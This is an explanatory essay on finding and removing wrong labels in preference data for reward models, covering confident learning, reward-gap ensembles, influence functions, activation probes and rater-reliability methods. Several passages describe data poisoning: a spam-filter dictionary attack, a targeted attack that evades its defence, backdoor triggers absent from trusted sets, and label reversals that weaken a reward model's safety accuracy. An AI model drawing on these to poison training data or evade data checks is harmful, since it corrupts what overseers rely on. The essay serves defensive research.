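The method's guarantees assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In shuffled pairs, the class is just the position of the better response, so this effectively means that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. Preference errors often depend on the content, so they don't fit this assumption well.

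Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They changed 20% or 40% of the labels at random, making some mix-ups between categories more common than others, which is the kind of error the method assumes. Between 67% and 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong, and it caught between 84% and 91% of the wrong labels. In one set of runs, deleting the flagged images raised the final classifier's accuracy from 78% to 91% when 20% of the labels were wrong, and from 60% to 87% when 40% were wrong. The whole process took less than three hours, including an hour for cross-checking and an hour for retraining, while a competing method took more than 20 hours.

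As with any filter, the method's precision would fall if errors were rarer. With 20% of labels wrong, it had a precision of 67% and a recall of 86%, so it flagged about 11% of the correctly labeled images. If it flagged wrong and correct labels at the same rates in a dataset with only 1% wrong labels, its precision would be about 8%, though a model trained on cleaner data would probably raise fewer false alarms.

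The evidence is weaker on real errors. Northcutt and colleagues ran confident learning on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and had people review 500 of the flagged images. The reviewers found a problem with 58% of these, but that figure includes photographs showing several objects and categories that overlap, as well as wrong labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors people recognised and those confident learning flagged.

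### The average reward gap

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, designed a label-error detector for preference pairs. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, each in a different random order. For every pair, they averaged the ten reward gaps, where a gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. An average well below zero suggests a wrong label, and one near zero suggests the responses are about equally good. In one near-zero pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. About a quarter of the training pairs in Anthropic-HH had an average below zero.

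This check requires ten training runs, while cross-checking with four folds requires the equivalent of about three. Unlike cross-checking, it uses models that have already trained on the labels they check, so it works only if the models learn the general pattern of the data and don't fit every exception.

The researchers checked the detector by using GPT-4 to label a separate validation set, which they sorted by average gap and divided into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the recorded ones for 96% of the pairs in the highest group, 54% in the group near zero and only 16% in the lowest. If GPT-4's labels were correct, most of the recorded labels in the lowest group were wrong.

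In a second test, Wang and colleagues split the training pairs into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths predicted the validation labels worse than chance. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because the researchers had selected those pairs for having labels that contradicted the usual pattern. A model trained on them would probably contradict it too, even if the labels expressed a genuine minority preference.

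Wang and colleagues mostly reversed or softened the suspect labels. Yeh and Li tested a version that removes them, in which eight reward models rank the pairs and the developer deletes the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The developer has to choose that percentage without knowing how many labels are wrong. If only 1% are wrong and the developer deletes the lowest 10%, at least 90% of the deleted labels will be correct.

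### Judges from outside the dataset

The first three detectors learn from the labels they are meant to check. A developer can instead use models trained on other data. Yeh and colleagues propose a committee of publicly available reward models. Each member votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. The filter deletes the pair if more than half the members vote against the label or, under a stricter rule, only if all do. Yeh and colleagues report that models trained on data cleaned this way significantly outperformed those trained on the original data.

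Alternatively, a single language model can score both responses. Yeh and Li gave GPT-4o the prompt and the two responses in random order, because the order can affect the model's scores. They counted the label as wrong if the rejected response scored higher.

Neither method requires the developer to train a detector. But a committee of six has to produce 12 scores for every pair of responses, and a commercial judge charges for each request. Both methods also depend on the outside judge's ratings matching the preferences of the people whose feedback the developer wants to learn from.

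Yeh and Li also favoured deletion by majority vote after comparing 13 cleaning methods. They read 50 of the pairs that their committee of six had flagged in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, and some had correct labels. Relabelling would not have helped in either case.

The researchers also read 100 Anthropic-HH pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed. The two responses in a pair were usually similar in quality. When both were harmful, GPT-4o was about as likely to keep the pair as to flag it. The researchers suggest that the committee removes more of these pairs because its votes are mixed. But if the six members voted at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so mixed votes alone would make the committee remove fewer of these pairs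 than a single judge.

Outside judges seem to work better where errors are easy to see. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check several public datasets and found a "non-negligible number" of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. Programming pairs had fewer such conflicts, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to notice. GPT-4 produced many of the labels in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, so a conflict over one of those labels is a disagreement between two AI systems and doesn't show which was wrong.

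### Combining detectors with verified labels

Some newer methods combine several checks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) starts with a small "gold" set of human-verified preference pairs. It trains a reward model on a larger set of less reliable labels, tests the model on the gold set, and relabels unverified pairs similar to the ones the model got wrong. In a second stage, it trains another reward model on verified human data alone and uses both models to select consistent pairs on a large scale, without further human work. The gold set serves as a partial reference, which most preference data lacks.

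*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses outside judges to build a test set for reward models. Three language models score each candidate from 1 to 5, and the researchers take the median and pair a strong candidate with a weaker one. A separate judge then compares the two, and the researchers keep only the pairs where it agrees about which is stronger. Two people check a sample. None of the judges is a model that wrote the candidates, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own output. Requiring this much agreement suits a test set, because its makers can discard as many doubtful pairs as they like. Applied to user feedback, a filter this strict would remove much of what the feedback could add to the judges' existing opinions.

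### When the detector learns the errors

A model trained for long enough can memorise wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues showed this using about a million Amazon product reviews, and estimated that 24% had the wrong star rating. A simple classifier trained on all the reviews reached 83.9% accuracy after five passes through the data and 86.3% after 20, then fell to 84.4% after 50. When the classifier was trained on reviews cleaned by confident learning, its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.8% and then 90.1% over the same numbers of passes.

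Memorisation is most dangerous for the reward-gap method. If the reward models fit every label in their training data, every gap will be positive and the filter will flag nothing. The usual remedy is early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on separate data stops improving. In the Amazon experiment, stopping after 20 passes would have avoided the later fall, but cleaning the data still gave a result 3.5 points higher than early stopping would have. The comparison somewhat favours cleaning, because the researchers built the noisy part of the dataset from reviews their own methods had flagged.

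Splitting the data into folds keeps a model from memorising an individual label, because the model that checks a pair did not train on it. It doesn't protect against an error that many raters share, because that error appears in every fold. Brodley and Friedl warn that high accuracy on held-out data may only show that a model has learned such errors well. Averaging ten reward models doesn't help either, because all ten learned from the same labels.

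*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic-HH after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for one model, and swapping about 33% halved it for a larger one. Accuracy didn't change in the same way, so a developer who watched only accuracy could misjudge how much the bad labels had weakened the model. Even with half the labels swapped, scores still tended to rise with response length, so random errors can also leave a filter biased against short answers.

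### Hard and rare examples

All four detectors can flag correct labels on hard examples, though for different reasons. Cross-checking and a reward-gap cutoff at zero flag any label that contradicts the model's prediction, including honest labels on close pairs. Confident learning spares most of these, but it flags more of them as the average confidence falls. If the average were 0.55 instead of 0.72, the filter would flag a label whenever the model gave the opposite label a probability of at least 0.55. An outside judge that can barely separate two responses still scores one higher unless they tie, so it can also contradict a correct label.

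Close pairs may make up much of what people disagree about. Yeh and colleagues reread part of Anthropic-HH and looked for the causes of unreliability in the pairs on which annotators often disagreed. Clear labelling mistakes accounted for only 2% of these cases, while subjective questions, different criteria and different standards for the same criterion accounted for 94%. Plain mistakes may make up more than 2% of all suspect labels, because annotators should agree about a plain mistake, which would keep it out of this group.

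Rare examples cause a different problem, because the model may be confident and wrong. In a hypothetical dataset, raters usually prefer the longer answer, but in a few dozen pairs the user has asked for a plain yes or no. A model that hasn't learned this exception will confidently predict that the longer answer is better, and even confident learning will flag the correct labels. Deleting them leaves the final model with fewer examples of the exception. The land-cover data had a similar imbalance: only 15 of the 3,398 places were broadleaf deciduous forest, so each filter had about ten examples of that type to learn from.

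Sarcasm was rare in the Amazon reviews. One customer gave a single star and commented, "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." Confident learning flagged the rating and suggested five stars. The classifier it used represented each review as an average over its words and short phrases, so it had little chance of recognising the tone.

Defenders of filtering reply that an ensemble can protect exceptions if its members differ enough. Brodley and Friedl's consensus rule keeps an example if even one member has learned the exception, which is why they used three kinds of learning program. Ten copies of one reward model that differ only in the order of their training data are more likely to miss the same exceptions.

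### When the judge has other preferences

An outside judge can be consistent and still prefer different responses than users do. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the probability that the AI judge prefers a response and the probability that people prefer it.

A small bias in the judge can become a large one in the filtered data. Suppose users choose the brief answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs and the long one in the other 400, while the judge picks the long answer 80% of the time, whatever the user chose. Deleting every label that contradicts the judge leaves 120 choices of the brief answer and 320 of the long one. The apparent preference for brief answers falls from 60% to 27%, even though every original label was correct.

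A committee reduces the influence of any one member's quirks, but its members may have learned from the same public datasets and share the biases in them. Asking a single judge the same question several times would reveal when two responses are close, but it wouldn't correct a consistent preference for long answers. Yeh and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes split its choices about evenly when researchers asked it several times to compare two similar responses.

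### Human review of flagged examples

The strongest reply to these objections is to let the detector choose which labels people check, and delete only those that a reviewer rejects. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) tested this use on 42,611 ratings of search results for music, video and mobile apps. Experts had already audited every rating for breaches of the guidelines. The researchers trained a program to predict those errors from details of the task, the annotator and the time spent.

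The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one wrong rating and one correct one, the program ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the application. Even so, checking the most suspicious ratings first made auditing 40% more efficient in the music application. The ratings followed detailed guidelines, so the experts had a firmer standard for judging them than exists for most chatbot preferences.

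The hypothetical filter flagged 5,850 of 100,000 pairs. At two minutes a pair, reviewing the flagged pairs would take 195 hours, while checking the whole dataset would take more than 3,300. Perfect reviewers would restore every good pair among those flagged, but they couldn't find the bad pairs that the filter had missed. Peters and colleagues point out that a detector is likely to miss errors when the model and the annotators misinterpret an example in the same way.

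Real reviewers also disagree with the original raters for reasons other than error. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. A reviewer can determine whether an answer followed an instruction to give a single number, but when two answers are close in quality, the review may only replace one person's preference with another's.

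## The case for removing the examples that cause a fault

A developer can trace a fault in the trained model to the training examples that produced it and remove those examples, even if their labels look right. This requires only a small set of trusted examples or a few examples of the unwanted behaviour, not a definition of a correct preference.

Supporters can point out that how harmful an example looks is a poor guide to its effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Such training also makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Another language model judged about 45% of the trained model's answers to test questions to be misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth with the greatest estimated effect on the fault lowered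 it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least estimated effect raised it to almost 55%. WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text, classed every example as harmful, but removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

The researchers then mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard ranked a bad example as more harmful than a good one 99.98% of the time, while the estimates of each example's effect did so only 92% of the time. Filtering by estimated effect still changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

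### Retraining without the example

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train with and without it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used this idea to protect SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' mail. Their attacker sends emails stuffed with ordinary words, sometimes a whole English dictionary. Once SpamBayes has learned from these emails as spam, it begins to block legitimate mail that uses the same words. The defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new email before the filter learns from it:

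1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for testing from the existing mail.
2. Train the filter once on the 20 emails and once on the 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this for five draws, and reject the new email if the average damage is large.

Every dictionary-attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while ordinary spam emails each added at most 4.4 such errors. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack email without a false alarm.

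SpamBayes trains on 20 emails almost instantly, but a reward model learns very little from 20 preference pairs. If a full training run takes an hour, retraining without each of 100,000 pairs in turn would take more than 11 years of computing. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a single pair changes the model so little that random differences between training runs could hide its effect.

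### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. The formula uses these quantities:

- L(z) is the loss on a training example z, and L(v) is the loss on a trusted example v.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how fast the loss on z changes as each of the model's weights increases.
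- H is the Hessian, a table that shows how fast each slope of the average training loss changes as each weight moves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns a push on the weights into the distance they move.
- n is the number of training examples.

Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss. The slope there is zero in every direction. Giving z a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to the slope, so the model's weights must move by some amount Δ until the slope is zero again. The move changes the slope of the average loss by about HΔ, which gives:

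HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

The loss on v then changes by ∇L(v)ᵀΔ, where ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Dividing by ε gives the influence:

influence of z on v = −∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive influence means more weight on z makes the model worse at v. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, which changes the loss on v by about −influence/n.

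A hypothetical reward model has only two weights, one for accuracy and one for length, and learns from 100 pairs of responses. In 50 pairs, the responses differ by one unit of accuracy, and raters chose the more accurate one 40 times. In the other 50, they differ by one unit of length, and raters chose the longer one 30 times. Training sets the weights to 1.386 for accuracy and 0.405 for length, which reproduce the raters' shares of 80% and 60%. The Hessian's diagonal entries are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 for accuracy and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 for length. Its other entries are zero because no pair differs in both accuracy and length.

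In the trusted pair, the better response is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter. The model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and the gradient of the loss is (−0.273, 0.273). For a training pair in which the rater chose the less accurate response, the gradient is (0.8, 0). Multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing 0.8 by 0.08, which gives (10, 0), so the influence is −(−0.273 × 10) = 2.73. The same calculation for each kind of pair gives:

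| Rater's choice | ∇L(z) | Influence on v | Predicted change in loss if removed | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | (−0.2, 0) | −0.68 | +0.0068 | +0.0070 |
| Less accurate | (0.8, 0) | +2.73 | −0.0273 | −0.0277 |
| Longer | (0, −0.4) | +0.91 | −0.0091 | −0.0091 |
| Shorter | (0, 0.6) | −1.36 | +0.0136 | +0.0143 |

The predictions are close to the true changes. Ratings that favor the longer response count as harmful because they pull the model away from the trusted pair, even though the raters may have meant them.

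Koh and Liang found a similarly close match when they removed single images from the training data of a simple handwritten-digit classifier. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts the formula to DPO. But the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 42 million adjustable weights, that is about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

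### Finding biased raters

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the method on a reward model of about that size. They planted two biases in sets of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. For the first, they marked the longer response as the chosen one in a random fifth of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For the second, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each response was, and reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response.

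The trusted set for length had 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the set for sycophancy had 171 pairs in which they had preferred the less flattering response. Given one reversed pair and one untouched pair, the influence scores ranked the reversed pair as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Ranking pairs by the reward model's confidence in each label, which amounts to reward-gap filtering with a single model, was right only 62% and 59% of the time. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy. Smaller trusted sets worked nearly as well, with little improvement beyond about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

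These scores are still too weak for automatic deletion. Catching 80% of the labels reversed for length also flagged about a third of the others, so only roughly 14% of the flagged labels had been reversed. Some of the others may have been biased before the experiment began. When the researchers applied the length test to the original labels, four annotators judged 47 of the 100 pairs scored as most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Two of the annotators were researchers on the study, but none of the four could see the original labels.

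Compressing each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes took about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, and calculating the scores then took a minute and a half. A developer could therefore test the same data for several faults with little extra computation.

### Matching a direction in the activations

A newer method avoids gradients and the Hessian altogether. It uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied it to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data. After DPO on 378,341 preference pairs, the model sometimes obeyed a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before DPO, it had refused such requests almost every time. The researchers traced the change in four steps:

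1. They collected 150 prompts for which the earlier version refused and the later one sometimes gave a harmful answer.
2. They fed both answers to the earlier version, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of the 150 differences was the probe, a direction that represents the fault.
3. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one.
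4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a harmful request, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these pairs; twenty language models had written the responses, and GPT-4o had graded them. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model rate every response for toxicity.

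### Removal or relabelling

Since most of the top pairs seemed to have the wrong response marked as chosen, Xiao and Aranguri tried both removing them and reversing their labels, and retrained the model each time. Without any change to the data, 7.63% of its answers to the test prompts were harmful. The rates after each change were:

| Pairs changed | Top-ranked, removed | Top-ranked, reversed | Random, removed | Random, reversed |
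|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.38% | 6.78% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 6.33% | 8.18% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 1.66% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

Reversing the 30,000 pairs selected by the ranking cut the rate of harmful answers by 78%, and removing those pairs cut it by 63%. But reversing random pairs cut it by 35%, so the ranking doesn't account for all of the improvement. It's also uncertain whether reversal works better than removal, because their results were only 1.2 points apart, while the three random removals gave rates up to 1.5 points apart.

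Reversal damaged the model's other abilities more than removal did. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, fell from 72.5% to about 68% after 30,000 reversals, but was 72.9% after removal. Reversing random pairs lowered the score by about as much, so the likely cause is the number of reversed labels rather than which pairs were reversed. Refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 11.2% with reversal and to 9.2% with removal.

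### Features that people can read

A probe shows that a pair matches the fault, but not what the pair and the fault have in common. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to show the reason by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a reward model's activations as a few active features from a list of 16,384. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable idea, such as a refusal to help with a crime. The researchers looked for the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses, asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32.

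Shi and colleagues gave a pair a higher score the more its chosen response activated safe features, and the less it activated unsafe ones, compared with the rejected response. They removed the lowest-scoring pairs from a set of about 102,000 and retrained. Removing 4% raised a small reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 92.3% to 94.2%, and a larger one's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing 2% to 10% of pairs at random gave the small model an accuracy between 91.2% and 93.0%, so its gain from the targeted removal is only slightly larger than chance variation. Removing more than 4% of the set by score brought no further improvement. The researchers suggest that the larger cuts discarded unusual but informative pairs.

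Their attack gives clearer evidence that the scores identify pairs that affect safety. Reversing the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores lowered the small model's safety accuracy to 83.1% and left its accuracy on ordinary chat almost unchanged. Reversing the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not harm safety.

### Faults that nobody has noticed

All these methods need a symptom to trace, and some faults produce none in the tests a developer runs. Nelson and colleagues found this weakness in their own defence, Reject On Negative Impact. An attacker who wanted to block one future email, such as a competitor's bid, could send spam containing words the bid was likely to use. The defence couldn't distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because the 50 test emails contained nothing like the bid. A backdoor in a language model poses the same problem if no trusted example contains the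 trigger.

Developers can search for changes in a model's behaviour without naming a fault in advance. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real users, compared the model's answers before and after DPO, and grouped the changes by the training pairs they resembled. The groups included bold titles, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. A person still had to read the groups and decide which were faults. The search covers only behaviour that appears in response to the sampled prompts, so it would probably miss a rare trigger.

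Another reply is that symptoms often turn up later, in tests on a new version or in users' complaints. The developer can then trace the fault and remove the examples that caused it before the next update. This limits how long a fault lasts, but it doesn't protect the first users who encounter it.

### A biased trusted set

The trusted examples contain a definition of a correct preference, so the claim that this approach needs none is only partly true. In the two-weight model, reversing the label of the trusted pair would change the sign of every influence in the table, and the developer would remove the choices that had been helping. Min and colleagues saw nearly this result when they searched for length bias using trusted pairs in which people had preferred the longer response. The scores ranked a pair with a reversed label as more harmful than an untouched one only 20% of the time, far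 worse than guessing.

Even a good trusted set can lead to overcorrection. In one test, Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the most harmful pairs, 1.5 times as many as they had corrupted. The reward model's accuracy on pairs with a short preferred response rose from 50% to 64%, higher than the 59% it reached with the uncorrupted data. On pairs with a long preferred response, it fell from 45% to 38%. Across all pairs, accuracy rose only from 47% to 49%, no better than guessing. The correction seems to have taught the model to favour short answers more than to recognise good ones.

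The examples must also resemble the training data. When the trusted pairs came from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are more varied than those in Anthropic-HH, the scores for length bias ranked the two pairs correctly 62% of the time instead of 80%.

Defenders can answer that 50 pairs are few enough for several people to read, discuss and correct, which nobody could do with the full dataset. A set that mixed short and long preferred responses still revealed some of the length bias, so the selection needn't be perfect. But people who disagree about what makes a good answer will also disagree about which 50 pairs to trust.

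### Estimates in large networks

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither assumption holds for a large neural network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in small image classifiers but often wrong in deep and wide ones. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) suggests that the approximation may be too coarse to predict the effect of one example in a large dataset. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering.

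*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) partly defends influence estimates. It argues that they accurately predict how a trained model would adjust to the removal of an example while staying close to its current weights and predictions, but not what would happen if training started again. The estimates may therefore suit a developer who wants to correct an existing model, but they are less useful to one who plans to delete the data and retrain.

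Influence estimates can be useful even when they are inexact, because developers delete examples in blocks and so need a good ranking more than an exact figure for each one. Paulo and colleagues sorted their examples of bad advice by estimated influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the group with the highest estimates and about 20 points lower for the group with the lowest. The other groups mostly followed the predicted order. But the estimates worked less well on models other than the one that produced them, so a developer may have to recompute them when the model changes.

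Activation methods have their own weaknesses. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that simple projections onto a direction, which resemble the probe, worked well when the training data was similar to the test questions but sometimes failed completely when it was not. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the probe did worse than the gradient method when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs and better when they removed 30,000.

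Removing the top-ranked examples may not fix a fault whose causes are spread through the data, even if the ranking is good. In the career-advice experiment, training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them, which helps explain why removing the worst fifth lowered the rate by only five points. Xiao and Aranguri got their best result by using the ranking to choose which sources to remove. They found the four language models whose responses were most overrepresented in the top 3,000 pairs and removed everything those models had contributed. With a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 prompts separately, this cut harmful answers from 7.63% to 1.17% without lowering the arithmetic score.

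## The case for judging the person who gave the feedback

With OLMo 2, the best remedy was to remove everything that a few language models had contributed. Some researchers would judge human sources similarly. They argue that a record of many labels is much stronger evidence of a person's honesty or care than a single label.

In a hypothetical service, one user in 20 is a troll who reverses 80% of their labels, and the rest are honest users who get 5% of theirs wrong. A reward model with 80% accuracy checks the labels and contradicts 23% of those from honest users and 68% of those from trolls. If it contradicts a user's only label, the probability that the user is a troll rises from 5% to 13%. If it contradicts seven of a user's ten labels, the probability rises to 88%, provided the model's errors are independent.

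### Known answers and repeated questions

The most direct way to measure reliability is to ask questions whose answers the developer already knows. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, did this with the paid workers who labelled part of their data. Each worker had to pass a test on five conversations. The researchers then hid one more conversation with a known answer among the real tasks, and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

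Most preference pairs have no known answer, so developers often compare a rater's labels with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works poorly on close pairs. Suppose careful raters and experts each choose the first response 60% of the time. A careful rater then agrees with an expert on 52% of such pairs, and someone who tosses a coin agrees on 50%. On three of four public datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels to tell a careful rater from a partly careless one with reasonable confidence. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check would require experts to label 10% to 50% of those pairs too, which could remove much of the benefit of using raters.

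The researchers propose showing a rater some pairs twice. If the rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, then:

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful rater's second answer is a guess. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of their answers, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. The test works for people with unusual tastes, since it compares each person's answers only with their own earlier ones. But it detects only carelessness, so a user who deliberately votes for every false answer would pass.

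### Estimating labels and error rates together

When several people rate the same pair, a developer can compare them with one another. A simple majority vote gives everyone equal weight, including the careless. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces it to a medical problem, recovering patients' true answers from the answers on record. The method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

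1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each rater's error rates.

The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) also describes a "one-coin" version, in which each rater has a single accuracy, a. If A and B are equally likely to be the better response beforehand, the formulas are:

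support for A = the product of a for each rater who chose A and (1 − a) for each who chose B

P(A is better) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

new a = the average probability that the rater's labels are right

In this hypothetical example, three raters judge six pairs:

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cara | Majority | P(majority is right), first estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
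| 1 | A | A | B | A | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | B | B | A | B | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | 96% | 97% |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | 96% | 90% |
| 5 | A | B | A | A | 50% | 35% |
| 6 | A | B | B | B | 50% | 35% |

Ana and Ben each match the majority on five of the six pairs, so their starting accuracy is 83%. Cara matches it on three, so hers is 50% and her votes have no effect at first. On pair 1, the support for A is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.5 and the support for B is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.5. The ratio is 25 to 1, which gives the 96% in the table. On pairs 5 and 6, Ana's and Ben's votes cancel out.

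The second step recalculates the accuracies. Ana's and Ben's become (4 × 0.96 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or 81%. Cara's becomes (3 × 0.04 + 0.96 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or 35%. An accuracy below 50% makes Cara's vote count against the response she chose, so the next estimate overturns the majority on pairs 5 and 6. Six pairs are far too few to judge a real person, but the same arithmetic applies to thousands of pairs.

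Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the full method to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 pairs. The method produced ties on 29% of pairs, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training. They also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, their method raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a Qwen model, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

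Much of the Llama model's gain may not have required estimating reliability. Without the extra weighting, the method had a win rate of 45.4%, compared with 45.2% from removing the pairs on which raters had said they were least confident. The difference was larger on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the win rates were 37.5% and 36.1% after correcting for answer length.

Dawid and Skene's method also treats all pairs with the same true label as equally hard, so a rater who happens to receive many close pairs can look unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an alternative that gives each rater a reliability, β, within the preference model. In the Bradley-Terry model, this number multiplies the score gap:

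P(A over B) = sigmoid(β × (r_A − r_B))

With a gap of 2, a rater with a β of 1 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.25 chooses it 62% of the time. With a gap of 0.2, the figures are 55% and 51%, so a label favoring the worse response in a close pair barely changes the estimate of either rater's β.

### Helpers and trolls

Users of a chatbot normally rate only the answers in their own conversations, so two people rarely rate the same one. Ju and colleagues at Meta therefore compared each user's labels with a model's predictions. They tested this on SafetyMix, a benchmark they built from 30,000 short texts that paid workers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe. In each run, they trained a classifier to recognise unsafe text, using 200 of the texts divided among simulated users, about ten each. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly,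 and half were trolls.

The researchers cross-checked the labels by folds and compared four rules for removing them:

- The per-example rule removes every label that the model contradicts.
- The per-user rule removes everything a user contributed if the model contradicts more than a certain share of that user's labels.
- The combined rule applies the per-user rule, then removes contradicted labels from the users who remain.
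- The soft rule removes an example if its score is too low, where score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(other examples by the same user).

In the soft rule, f(x) is the probability the model gives the user's label, and g is the average of f over the user's other examples. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the example itself counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives one of the user's labels a probability of 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65, but if they average 0.2, it is 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second.

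The trained classifiers had these error rates:

| Rule | No trolls | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls label 80% at random | Trolls submit hard unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-example | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Per-user | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
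| Soft | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

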